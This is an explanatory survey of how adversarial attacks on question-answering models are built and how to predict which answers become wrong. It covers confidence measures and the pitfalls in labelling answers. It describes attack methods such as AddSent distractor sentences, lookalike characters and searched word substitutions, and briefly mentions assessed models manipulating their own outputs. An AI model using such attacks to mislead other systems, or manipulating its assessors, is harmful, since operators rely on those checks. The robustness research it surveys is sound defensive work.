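# Predicting which answers a question-answering model will get wrong under adversarial attack

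## What an error predictor does, and how attacks make question-answering models fail

An error predictor is a program that estimates how likely another program's answer is to be wrong. The other program, the target model, answers questions asked in ordinary language, often using a passage that comes with the question. Target models make errors on ordinary text, and they make far more when someone changes the text in small ways that would mislead few human readers. A perturbation is a change meant to leave the right answer the same, and an attack is a perturbation made or chosen to cause errors. In *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021) attacked two reading-comprehension models and trained another model to predict which of their answers were wrong. The operator of a question-answering system could use such predictions to withhold doubtful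 answers or send them to a person for checking.

### Picking an answer out of a passage

In extractive question answering, the answer is always a run of words, or span, from a given passage. The standard dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To make it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text, which gave 107,785 question-answer pairs.

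*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses a three-sentence SQuAD passage from the article on Super Bowl 50. Two sentences are about Peyton Manning, who at 39 became the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl. The third names the previous record holder, John Elway, who was 38 when he "led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII". The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" and the correct span is "John Elway". The passage has 66 words, which gives 2,211 possible spans. Many extractive models score each word as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer, then return the span with the highest combined score.

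A language model asked the same question replies in its own words, perhaps "It was John Elway of the Broncos", and may have no passage to work from. The reply is harder to check because there is no fixed list of candidate answers. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, first scored replies by searching them for the exact text of the reference answer. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from several passages, this method marked 36 of 200 sampled replies wrong even though their meaning was right, because of differences such as "3" against "three". They then used a second language model as judge, as did Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) in *MUDDLE*. A hand check of 400 of the judge's decisions in the study by Gao and colleagues still found 17 right answers that it had rejected. So in open-ended answering, some of the replies that an error predictor learns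 to treat as errors are right answers that were scored as wrong.

### Four attacks on one question

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the 2021 study, describe how to carry out three common types of attack: lookalike characters, word substitution and paraphrase. The fourth type, an added distractor sentence, comes from Jia and Liang. The examples below show how each attack might change the Elway item. The distractor is the real one, and the other three are illustrations.

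| Attack type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike characters | led the Broncos to victory | No visible change, but the computer receives a Cyrillic letter wherever the text shows an "o" |
| Word substitution | led the Broncos to victory | headed the Broncos to win |
| Paraphrase | the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl | no quarterback had appeared in a Super Bowl at a greater age |
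| Added distractor | (end of the passage) | Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. |

A model receives text as codes for characters or pieces of words, so a Cyrillic letter that no reader would notice can turn a familiar word into an unknown one. Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the characters in a passage this way. For word substitution, they replaced a random quarter of the words with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a published set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. This method ignores the surrounding sentence, so in their example from a physics passage, "forces" became "troops". For paraphrase, they ran whole sentences through a rewriting system based on machine translation. They never altered the answer span and paraphrased only sentences that did not contain it, so the paraphrase in the table changes Manning's sentence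 and not Elway's.

Distractors exploit a different weakness from the other three. A lookalike letter or a paraphrase works when the model treats the same content as different, which Jia and Liang call oversensitivity. The Jeff Dean sentence adds new content that answers another question, and it works when the model mistakes that content for an answer to this one, which they call overstability. They chose to work on overstability partly because good automatic paraphrasing was hard to come by in 2017 and most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

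### How distractors became a standard test

Jia and Liang's main method is AddSent. A program first alters the question so that a statement built from it cannot answer the original. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with near neighbours in GloVe. In the football example, "Super Bowl XXXIII" evidently became "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and 38 became 37. The program then picks a stock false answer of the right kind ("Jeff Dean" for a person's name) and uses about fifty hand-written rules to turn the altered question and false answer into a statement. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and other workers remove any sentence that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer. AddSent tries the remaining versions, up to five, on the target model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. BiDAF Ensemble, a reading-comprehension system of the time,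 answered "John Elway" before the sentence was added and "Jeff Dean" after.

On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent cut the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the right answer.) Part of that drop comes from trying up to five sentences and keeping the most harmful one. A variant called AddOneSent adds one approved sentence at random, without consulting the target model. The same models averaged 46.6 with this variant, so the search for the worst sentence accounts for roughly a quarter of the drop. Human readers' scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 under AddOneSent. In 96.6% of the model failures that Jia and Liang analysed, the wrong answer lay inside the added sentence. Another attack, AddAny, searches for the ten words that do the most harm, grammatical or not. It cut the average F1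 of four models to 6.7.

Retraining helped less than it first appeared to. A BiDAF model trained on both clean and attacked examples scored 70.4 under AddSent, compared with 34.8 for the original model. When Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start of the passage and changed the stock false answers, the retrained model's score fell to 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the familiar false names. An error predictor could learn a similar shortcut, such as marking every answer from the last sentence as wrong. That rule would do very well against AddSent but would fail if the distractor moved.

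Later models resist AddSent better, but distractors chosen to mislead still lower their accuracy considerably. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, report that ELECTRA-base, a small language model trained to extract answers, got 85.5% of clean SQuAD answers exactly right and 68.9% under AddSent. Further training on AddSent examples shrank the gap to under one point, but the model was trained and tested on the same attack. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant sentence to each medical exam question, selected for how strongly it misled a separate reference model, and the accuracy of nine open-weight models fell by 19 to 32 points. Accuracy falls much less when the distractors aren't chosen to mislead. When Luo and colleagues surrounded the relevant document with four others on similar topics, three commercial models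 lost between one and six points.

### The error predictor as a function

Write *x* for the input, meaning passage and question together, and *ŷ* for the target model's answer. Write *c* for its confidence, a number taken from the target model that should rise with the chance that the answer is right. An error predictor is then a function *g*:

*g*(*x*, *ŷ*, *c*) = estimated probability that *ŷ* is wrong

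The inputs to *g* do not include the right answer. Developers need it only for training, when they run the target model on questions whose answers they know, mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and fit *g* to the marks. In the football example, *g* could use the model's confidence, the position of "Jeff Dean" at the end of the passage, and the mismatch between "Champ Bowl XXXIV" and the wording of the question.

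Error predictors go by several names. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, call theirs a calibrator and use it to decide when a system should abstain from answering. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, call a similar predictor an assessor. An assessor estimates the probability of success, so *g* should be compared with one minus its output.

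### Attacked, changed, wrong

An error predictor only has to determine whether the answer is wrong. Whether the input was attacked and whether the answer changed are separate questions. The three are easy to confuse in the Jeff Dean case because the input was attacked, the answer changed, and the new answer is wrong.

Models still answer many attacked questions correctly. Jia and Liang found that short questions are safer. Of the attacked questions that BiDAF Ensemble still got right, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those the attack caused it to get wrong. They attribute this to AddSent always changing at least one word of the question, since one change in a short question can leave the distractor with little resemblance to the original. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reports that the distractor also tended to fail when it lacked a word of the question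 on which the model's answer had depended heavily.

*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) shows the practical difference between detecting attacks and predicting errors. In one experiment, it used only altered AddSent examples, so every test passage contained a distractor. A perfect attack detector would flag all of them and be no help in choosing which answers to trust. The paper's error predictor ranked the answers of RoBERTa, the target model, from most to least likely to be correct. The top quarter had an F1 of 92.3, compared with 72.4 for the quarter in which RoBERTa's top probability was highest.

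Question-answering models also make errors when no one is attacking them. BiDAF Ensemble, for example, had an F1 of only 80.0 on clean SQuAD questions. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) distinguishes natural errors from adversarial errors in image recognition and presents one method to detect both. An error predictor for question answering also has to detect both kinds.

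Checking whether an attack changed an answer is mainly a task for researchers, because it requires both the clean and the attacked versions of the input, and a deployed system receives only one. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), a study of questions about companies, reports one such measure, a "distraction rate", which is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong when irrelevant text is present. This rate isolates the harm the text does, but it leaves out answers that were already wrong. An answer can also change for the better. Wu and colleagues noticed that paraphrasing a passage occasionally turned a wrong answer into a right one, and they guessed that the rewriting had removed distracting words.

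Kamath and colleagues distinguish error prediction from two more related tasks, detecting unusual inputs and detecting unanswerable questions. A system that abstained on every unfamiliar question would discard many good answers, because models get a fair share of those questions right. A question is unanswerable when nobody could find the answer in the passage. The Elway question is still answerable with the distractor in place, so a wrong answer to it is the model's error.

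### Predicting before the model runs, or after it has answered

Because *g* takes the answer and the confidence as inputs, it can run only after the target model has finished. Without them it becomes *g*(*x*), a forecast from the question and passage alone. Pacchiardi and colleagues require their assessors to work this way, except that an assessor may also use the target model's internal activations on the input. Their simplest assessors don't use these activations. An operator with a forecast can refuse the question, assign a person to supervise, or send the question to a more reliable model, without first producing an answer that was likely to be wrong. A company that spreads its traffic over several language models probably has the most to gain. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) lists both advance rejection and routing among the uses of assessors.

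Predicting errors after the model has answered is useful for deciding whether to rely on that answer. A search engine could use the prediction to determine whether to display an extracted answer, and an editor could use it to choose which of a thousand machine answers to check by hand.

Under attack, predicting errors after the model answers has a clear advantage. A predictor that sees only the input can use the presence of the Jeff Dean sentence, but it needs the answer to tell whether the target model chose Dean or Elway. But the answer and the confidence both come from the model under attack, so anyone who can manipulate them can also influence the error predictor. Pacchiardi and colleagues give a similar reason for excluding outputs, which is that it makes assessors robust to manipulation by the language models they assess.

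If a language model writes out its reasoning, an error predictor can also run partway through. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations. It was applied 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) into the reasoning, before any answer had appeared. Given one run that would end in a wrong answer and one that would end in a right answer, the probe ranked the first as riskier about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 45 of the 412 answers in that test were wrong, so this figure is rough. If the result holds up, an operator could stop a doubtful run early and use only a fraction of the computation.

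## Making the attacked questions and deciding which answers are wrong

To build training data for an error predictor, developers attack a set of questions, check that the reference answers are still correct, run the target model and mark its answers right or wrong. These marks are the predictor's only standard for which answers are wrong, so it also learns any mistakes in them.

### Random noise, fixed rewrites and searched attacks

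The easiest way to make attacked questions is to add random noise. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) put typing errors into 10, 30 or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions, and made other versions with doubled or missing letters. One question began "Which ov thr following fallacies happens". They tested twelve open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the largest drop in accuracy was 10.6%, for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct with typing errors. On some other tests, a few models scored slightly higher with the noise than without it. Repeating the MMLU runs with three random seeds gave standard deviations of half a point to one point, so very small gains and losses may be due to chance.

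A fixed rewrite changes a question's wording by a set method, without using the target model. In a typical case, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a language model to paraphrase nearly 54,000 benchmark questions five times each, and kept the answer options in their original order.

Fixed rewrites can still lower accuracy sharply if they affect a weak part of the system. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, rewrote questions for a system that finds answers in a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. The system's accuracy was 52.9% on the clean questions, 20.3% when they replaced one phrase with a synonym, and 0.68% when they restructured the question, for example by reversing the order of its reasoning steps. Almost all of the drop from restructuring came from the stage that selects which part of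 the graph to search.

A searched attack tries changes on the target model until one works. QA-Attack, which Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deceiving question-answering models*, searches for word substitutions. The program estimates which words in the passage matter most to the model's answer, replaces a few of them (usually five) with words suggested by a language model, and keeps a version that changes the answer. On SQuAD, it cut the F1 scores of two older language models, T5 from 88.9 to 4.67 and BERT from 88.5 to 6.42. A longer search makes the attack stronger. T5's score was 8.52 with one candidate replacement per word and 2.17 with three.

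These figures are reliable only as evidence of a near-total collapse. For T5 under attack, Li and colleagues report an exact-match score of 5.68 and an F1 of 4.67. By the standard definitions, exact match cannot be higher than F1, because every exact match also earns full F1. Several of their other results have the same error.

Searching for changes that fool the model affects which errors end up in the data. Random noise alters words regardless of the model, so it probably causes errors mainly on questions the model was only just getting right. A search can also cause errors on questions the model would otherwise answer reliably. Among the altered versions that change the answer, QA-Attack keeps the one with the largest gap between the model's scores before and after the change. This rule may favour high-confidence errors, which are the hardest for an error predictor to catch.

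Errors found by search can also be specific to one model. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) looks for changes to MMLU questions that make one chosen model fail without lowering other models' scores. An error predictor trained on such data could work poorly on a different target model, so developers probably need to repeat the search whenever they replace the model.

A useful training set also needs plenty of both right and wrong answers within each attack type. About 95% of T5's answers were wrong under QA-Attack, so a predictor that had learned only to detect the attack could mark every attacked answer as wrong and be about 95% accurate. Light noise causes the opposite problem because it changes few answers. Developers can get enough of both by varying the strength of the attack, for example with the three noise levels in *LANTERN* or searches of different lengths.

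### Checking that the right answer survived

Sometimes an attack changes the correct answer. Li and colleagues point out that replacing "always" with "sometimes" can reverse the correct answer to a yes/no question. They compared the original and altered passages using automatic similarity measures, without human checks. T5's F1 fell from 85.2 to 8.64 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, but some of the answers counted as wrong may be correct for passages whose meaning had changed.

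Changing characters is less likely to alter a text's meaning than changing words. In *HotFlip* (2017), character changes lowered the median accuracy of people classifying the text only from 87.49% to 85.71%. But for every word-substitution attack in *BERT is Robust!* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the new words preserved the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people rated how well word-based attacks preserved the original meaning on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.11.

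The wording of the check affects its result. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) advises against asking reviewers whether two texts are similar, because texts that differ by a few words can look similar but mean different things. It recommends asking instead whether the changes preserve the meaning, and keeping an item only if the average rating is at least 4 out of 5.

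For question answering, the check can be narrower, since a paraphrase may lose some nuance without changing the answer. In *Brittlebench* (2026), three experts judged whether each change had altered or removed information needed to reach the reference answer. A language model made the same judgement on 2,400 items, and its agreement with the experts was 0.94. Kumar and Mishra did most of their checking automatically, by querying the knowledge graph to see whether each rewritten question still had the same answer, and 94.1% passed. They also read 500 samples of each attack type. Few question-answering tasks have a database that allows the automatic check.

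A language model is a less reliable reviewer of rewrites when they come from an attack. *SPARTA* (2025) studies attacks on the written instructions given to an image-recognition system. On 310 hand-labelled pairs of original and attacked instructions, its model reviewer had low precision, meaning that it approved many rewrites that people rejected. Most of its mistakes were on rewrites it had given the top score. This is probably because a search for text that misleads one model also finds text that misleads another. People should therefore check at least a sample of the rewrites from any attack that uses search.

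Some reference answers are wrong before anyone attacks the question. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, sampled 200 questions from four reading-comprehension datasets and discarded 39 because the reference answer was incorrect.

A mislabelled item trains the predictor to class a correct answer as wrong, or a wrong answer as correct. Random labelling errors make the pattern harder to learn, while errors concentrated in one attack type make the predictor overestimate how often that attack causes wrong answers. This is most likely with word substitution, because readers often think it changes the meaning.

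Wrong labels also distort the test of a finished predictor. The usual test score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen right one. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived the effect of labelling mistakes that are unrelated to the risk estimate. Let *p* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *q* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula simplifies to:

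measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*p* + *q* − 1)

If *p* and *q* are both 0.9, a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.85 appears to score 0.78. The AUROC of every predictor tested on the same labels shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the better predictor still scores higher on average. This is no longer guaranteed when the labelling mistakes are related to the risk estimate, which can easily happen when a program marks the answers.

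### Marking answers right or wrong

Developers mark answers in three main ways. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is the same as the reference, apart from details such as capital letters and articles. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit, and developers set a cut-off score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The third way is to ask a language model whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing.

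The question about John Elway shows how they can disagree. The replies below are illustrations, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reply (reference: "John Elway") | Exact match | F1 | A careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Elway | Right | 1.00 | Right |
| The quarterback was John Elway of the Denver Broncos | Wrong | 0.44 | Right |
| John Smith | Wrong | 0.50 | Wrong |

The full sentence is correct and contains both words of the reference, but five of its seven counted words are extra. It therefore scores lower than "John Smith", which is incorrect but shares one word out of two, so no cut-off accepts the correct reply and rejects the incorrect one. A cut-off of 0.3, which some studies use, accepts both, and one just above 0.5 rejects both. A good model judge would mark all three correctly.

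Ho and colleagues compared each method's marks with human marks on 1,288 answers from eight language models. The average correlation with the human marks was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1 with a cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raised the F1 correlation only to 0.45. The best of three model judges, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85. Many disagreements came from trivial differences, such as an answer of "38 years" where the reference was a plain number. In the most extreme case, exact match marked 0.1% of Mixtral 8x7B's answers right on DROP, a dataset of questions involving numbers, while the Qwen judge marked 60.6% right. An error predictor trained on those exact-match labels would learn to predict that almost all of Mixtral's answers on DROP are wrong.

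This problem affects extractive models less because they return short spans, but the boundaries of those spans can still differ slightly from the reference. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh classed 640 of 2,089 errors by ELECTRA-small, a smaller version of ELECTRA-base, as partial matches. One example is "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos", which many readers would accept.

Model judges vary in quality. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 of them with human markers and found that 27 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Ho and colleagues found that their judges were good at marking numerical answers and weaker on answers such as job titles. They saw no sign that a model favours its own answers when judging.

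### How answer length gets into the labels

The long sentence about Elway lost marks only because of its length. Santilli and colleagues show how this penalty can make a confidence measure look better than it is. One common measure is the probability the model gives to its whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each of these is below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. They also tend to get lower F1 scores. The measure and F1 are therefore correlated partly because both tend to fall with length, whether or not the answer is right.

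To test for this, they compared eight confidence measures across four models and four datasets, and also scored answers by length alone. Length did about as well as the confidence measures when the labels came from word overlap or a similar automatic comparison, but ranked last when they came from a model judge. They also trained probes on the target models' activations, and the probes' ranking changed greatly with the labeling method.

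An error predictor trained on overlap labels would probably learn to treat long answers as wrong. It would look accurate as long as the test labels had the same bias. It would also exaggerate the harm from any attack that made the target model's answers longer.

Santilli and colleagues recommend using a model as the judge, which agreed best with human markers on a set of 450 answers. They warn against using the same model to supply the confidence, because its mistakes in the two roles may coincide. An overlap score that counts only how much of the reference appears in the reply avoids the length penalty, but a model can raise its score by listing several possible answers.

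Errors in automatic marking can change which confidence measure looks best. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) marked the answers of four language models both by hand and automatically, then ranked seven confidence measures under each set of marks. Inaccurate marking hurt the best measures most. For Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the best measure had an AUROC of 0.82 with human marks and the worst had 0.67. With the least accurate automatic markers, the best measure's average fell to 0.71 and the worst measure's rose to 0.96. Choosing a marker that agrees better with people does not fully solve this, because even markers with about equal agreement sometimes produced different rankings.

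*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that a researcher can make a favoured confidence measure rank higher by choosing the marking method to suit it. Of the 61 papers in Ilia and Aziz's survey that used automatic marking, only 14 checked it against human marks. Ilia and Aziz could tell good markers from bad ones with about 100 hand-marked answers for each combination of model and dataset, so the check can be small. They advise repeating the comparison of confidence measures with the human marks, because a marker's overall accuracy doesn't reliably predict how it will affect the ranking.

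### Questions the model already got wrong

Some answers that are wrong under attack were also wrong on the clean input. The error analysis of AddSent by Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh shows what happens when researchers count them all together. They sorted all 2,089 errors that ELECTRA-small made on the AddSent test set:

| What the model returned | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong phrase | 790 | 37.8% |
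| A partial match | 640 | 30.6% |
| Words from a distractor | 432 | 20.7% |
| A wrong year | 103 | 4.9% |
| Other | 124 | 5.9% |

They also sorted the same errors by language pattern, with some errors in more than one group. Negation was the most common pattern, with 845 errors, followed by confusion between similar names, places or dates, with 625. These counts do not establish what caused the errors. When they gave the larger ELECTRA-base further training aimed at negation, its exact-match score on AddSent rose by only 0.50 points, compared with 1.46 points for training aimed at similar names and dates.

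The totals are also inconsistent. One breakdown implies that ELECTRA-small answered 1,471 of 3,560 questions correctly, or 41%, but the headline score is 54%. The conclusion mentions only 200 failures. The categories are a useful rough guide to the kinds of error, but the percentages are less trustworthy.

ELECTRA-small missed about 22% of clean SQuAD questions. At that rate, it would have missed roughly 780 of the 3,560 AddSent questions without any attack, more than a third of the errors in the table. Jia and Liang excluded such errors by analysing only questions that a model had answered correctly before the attack. This helps explain why they traced 96.6% of failures to the added sentence, compared with 21% here. But removing 780 unrelated errors would raise the 21% only to about a third, so the two studies probably also sorted errors differently.

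Dropping questions that the model got wrong on clean input is sensible for measuring the harm an attack does, but it skews the data for training an error predictor. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 clean questions correctly, and an attack makes 240 of those answers wrong and 20 of the other 200 right. After the attack, 420 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, or 42%. If developers keep only the 800 questions that the model first answered correctly, the error rate in the training data is 30%. A predictor trained on that data would tend to underestimate the risk of error in use, and its training data would include none of the questions that the model gets wrong without an attack.

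The filter also hides how attacks affect answers that were already wrong. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) counts changes to right and wrong answers separately. In one test, an attack changed 25.4% of the answers that Llama-3-8B originally got right and 47.1% of those it got wrong.

If the predictor has to catch every kind of error, it is better to keep all the questions and record whether the model answered the clean version of each one correctly. Developers can use this record to count the errors the attack caused, but they have to leave it out of the predictor's inputs because it won't be available when the predictor is in use.

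## Measuring the model's confidence, and how attacks distort it

Once the answers are marked right or wrong, developers need the target model's confidence, the remaining input to the error predictor. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can read the probabilities it computes as it produces an answer. Many commercial language models return only text, so to estimate a model's confidence, users have to ask it the same question several times or ask it to rate its confidence.

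### Measures that use the model's probabilities

MaxProb is the probability the model gives to the answer it chose. The margin is the gap between that probability and the runner-up's. If a reading-comprehension model gives "John Elway" a probability of 0.6 and "Jeff Dean" 0.3, MaxProb is 0.6 and the margin is 0.3. Both measures use probabilities the model already computes to choose an answer.

A language model has no ready-made probability for each option in a multiple-choice question, so developers construct one. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, uses a common method. The model gives each token of an option a probability, based on the question and the tokens before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score *s*ᵢ for option *i*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

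*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ₘ)

MaxProb is the largest *p*ᵢ. Longer options tend to get lower scores, so many researchers divide each score by the option's number of tokens. This can change the confidence a lot. For example, if two options of four tokens each have scores of −4 and −8, softmax gives the better one a probability of 0.98. After the division, the scores are −1 and −2, and that option's probability is only 0.73.

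Developers measure a model's confidence in a free-form reply by the probability of the whole reply or the average log probability of its tokens. Perplexity is a common measure calculated from that average, and lower perplexity means higher confidence. These measures apply to one exact wording, so if a model divides its probability among "Elway", "John Elway" and "It was John Elway", each reply can get a low probability even though they all name the same man.

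Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the candidates:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The entropy *H* is 0 when one candidate has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when all *n* candidates are equally likely. Dividing *H* by ln *n* gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. Subtracting normalised entropy from 1 gives a confidence score.

### Asking again, and asking the model about its answer

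To measure agreement, developers ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and calculate the share of replies that give the most common answer. If seven of ten replies name Elway and three name Dean, agreement is 0.7. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) describes a refinement called semantic entropy, which groups the replies by meaning and takes the entropy of the groups. If each group's probability is its share of the replies, the seven-to-three split has an entropy of 0.61, compared with 0 for ten replies that agree.

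*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as entropy from a single reply. It also describes a probe that needs less computation because it estimates semantic entropy from the model's activations. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the real values, and it added less than a millisecond per token, but it needs access to the model's internals.

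The simplest way to get a model's confidence from text is to ask for a percentage. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, show the model its answer and ask for a number from 0 to 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead uses ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a range of ten percentage points. The prompt affects the number, so 80% from one prompt may not mean the same as 80% from another. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* reports much lower confidence when the model rates each step of its reasoning before giving an overall figure.

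P(True) is the model's own judgement of whether its answer is true. Developers show the model the question and its answer, ask for "True" or "False", and read the probabilities of the two words:

P(True) = *p*(True) / (*p*(True) + *p*(False))

If "True" has probability 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Another version also shows the model several of its sampled answers and 20 worked examples. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* describes this version as computationally demanding but very strong.

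| Measure | Needs probabilities? | Cost beyond producing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | Yes | None |
| Margin | Yes, for the top two answers | None |
| Entropy | Yes, for every candidate | None |
| Agreement | No | Several more replies, up to 30 in some studies |
| Stated percentage | No | A few more words, or one short request |
| P(True) | Yes, for "True" and "False" | One short request, or much more with samples and examples |

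P(True) requires an extra request, but it sometimes separates right answers from wrong ones much better than MaxProb does. Phalod compared the two on clean multiple-choice questions, using scores divided by length. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard reasoning questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886 and MaxProb had 0.555. The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, with AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.593. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 with MaxProb to 0.363 with P(True), so P(True) usually gave its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception will probably also rate it as true when asked to check it. Summing the scores without dividing by length often gave a stronger baseline, with no extra request.

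### Why a tie can look like confidence

Wu and colleagues needed a single confidence for models that choose a start word and an end word. They used entropy:

confidence = 1 − (*H*ₙ(*s*) + *H*ₙ(*e*)) / 2

Here *s* and *e* are the model's probabilities for the start word and the end word, spread over the *n* words of the passage, and *H*ₙ is normalised entropy.

Suppose the passage has 100 words, including the Jeff Dean sentence. The model gives "John" and "Jeff" a probability of 0.5 each as the start of the answer, and "Elway" and "Dean" 0.5 each as the end. Each distribution has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. The maximum for 100 words is ln 100, or 4.605, so the normalised entropy is 0.15 and the entropy-based confidence is 0.85. This confidence is high even though the two names are equally likely, while MaxProb is only 0.5 and the margin is 0.

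The entropy measure gives such a high figure because the model assigns no probability to 98 of the 100 words. How it divides the probability between the other two hardly affects the result. If the model gave Elway 0.9 and the other word 0.1, the confidence would be 0.93, only 0.08 higher than for the tie. The problem is slightly worse in longer passages, where the same tie gives 0.88 for 400 words.

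A distractor is designed to add one more plausible answer, so it can easily produce this kind of near-tie. The margin would then be a much better warning than entropy. Entropy is more useful against an attack that garbles the text and makes the model spread its probability over many words. None of the three measures helps if the model gives almost all its probability to "Jeff Dean", because they all indicate high confidence in a wrong answer.

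The 2021 study applied the formula differently to BERT, one of its two models. The BERT software gave only the probabilities of the chosen start and end words, so Wu and colleagues assumed that all other words shared the remainder equally. In the tie, this assumption gives one word 0.5 and each of the other 99 about 0.005. The normalised entropy is then 0.65 and the confidence is 0.35, whereas the full formula gives a confidence of 0.85 for the same model output. For a passage of a given length, the BERT version depends only on the probabilities of the chosen words, so it is close to a rescaled MaxProb and detects a tie better than the full formula does.

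Splitting the remaining probability equally gives the highest entropy possible for a given top probability, so the approximation can only lower the measured confidence. Wu and colleagues found that BERT was less confident in its errors than their other model, a BiDAF system using ELMo word vectors, and considered this an advantage of BERT. But they used full distributions for the BiDAF system and the approximation for BERT, so some or all of the difference may come from the approximation.

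### Training on perturbed text made errors more confident

Wu and colleagues trained versions of each model on clean text, on text with half or all of the examples perturbed, and on clean and perturbed examples together. They tested every version on perturbed passages. In models trained only on clean text, lookalike characters produced more uncertainty than word substitutions or paraphrases. Lookalike characters also caused the most errors, so the drop in confidence is useful for predicting errors.

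Among models trained on perturbed text, word substitutions gave the most high-confidence errors, possibly because the substitutes are ordinary words with misleading meanings. Some of these errors may also be reasonable readings of passages whose meaning had changed. Two people checked a sample of the altered passages and judged that 65% of those with word substitutions had kept their meaning, compared with 83% of those that were paraphrased.

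The amount of perturbed training text also affected confidence. Wu and colleagues looked at BERT's wrong answers on SQuAD passages with lookalike characters. Confidence in these answers ranged from 0 to 1 for versions trained on clean or half-perturbed text, but was above 0.8 for versions trained on fully perturbed text or on clean and perturbed text together. By the BERT formula, a confidence of 0.8 in a 100-word passage means a probability of about 0.88 for each chosen word.

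Training on fully perturbed text also cut errors from 4,028 to 1,856, so it was an effective defence. But a fixed confidence cut-off that had caught many errors before the training could miss most errors afterwards. It is unclear whether confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, because Wu and colleagues plotted only the wrong ones. If the model became even more confident in its right answers, its confidence could still have separated them from the wrong ones.

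### Typing errors and reworded instructions

Light noise does little harm to most confidence measures. Bakman and colleagues tested 19 of them on two language models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, using factual questions from TriviaQA and maths problems from GSM8K. When they changed one or two characters in each question, most measures ranked right and wrong answers about as well as before. Adding earlier chat messages before the question also had little effect on most measures, but a prompt written to inflate the model's confidence did much more damage. Changing one or two characters is a milder test than that of Wu and colleagues, who replaced a quarter of all characters.

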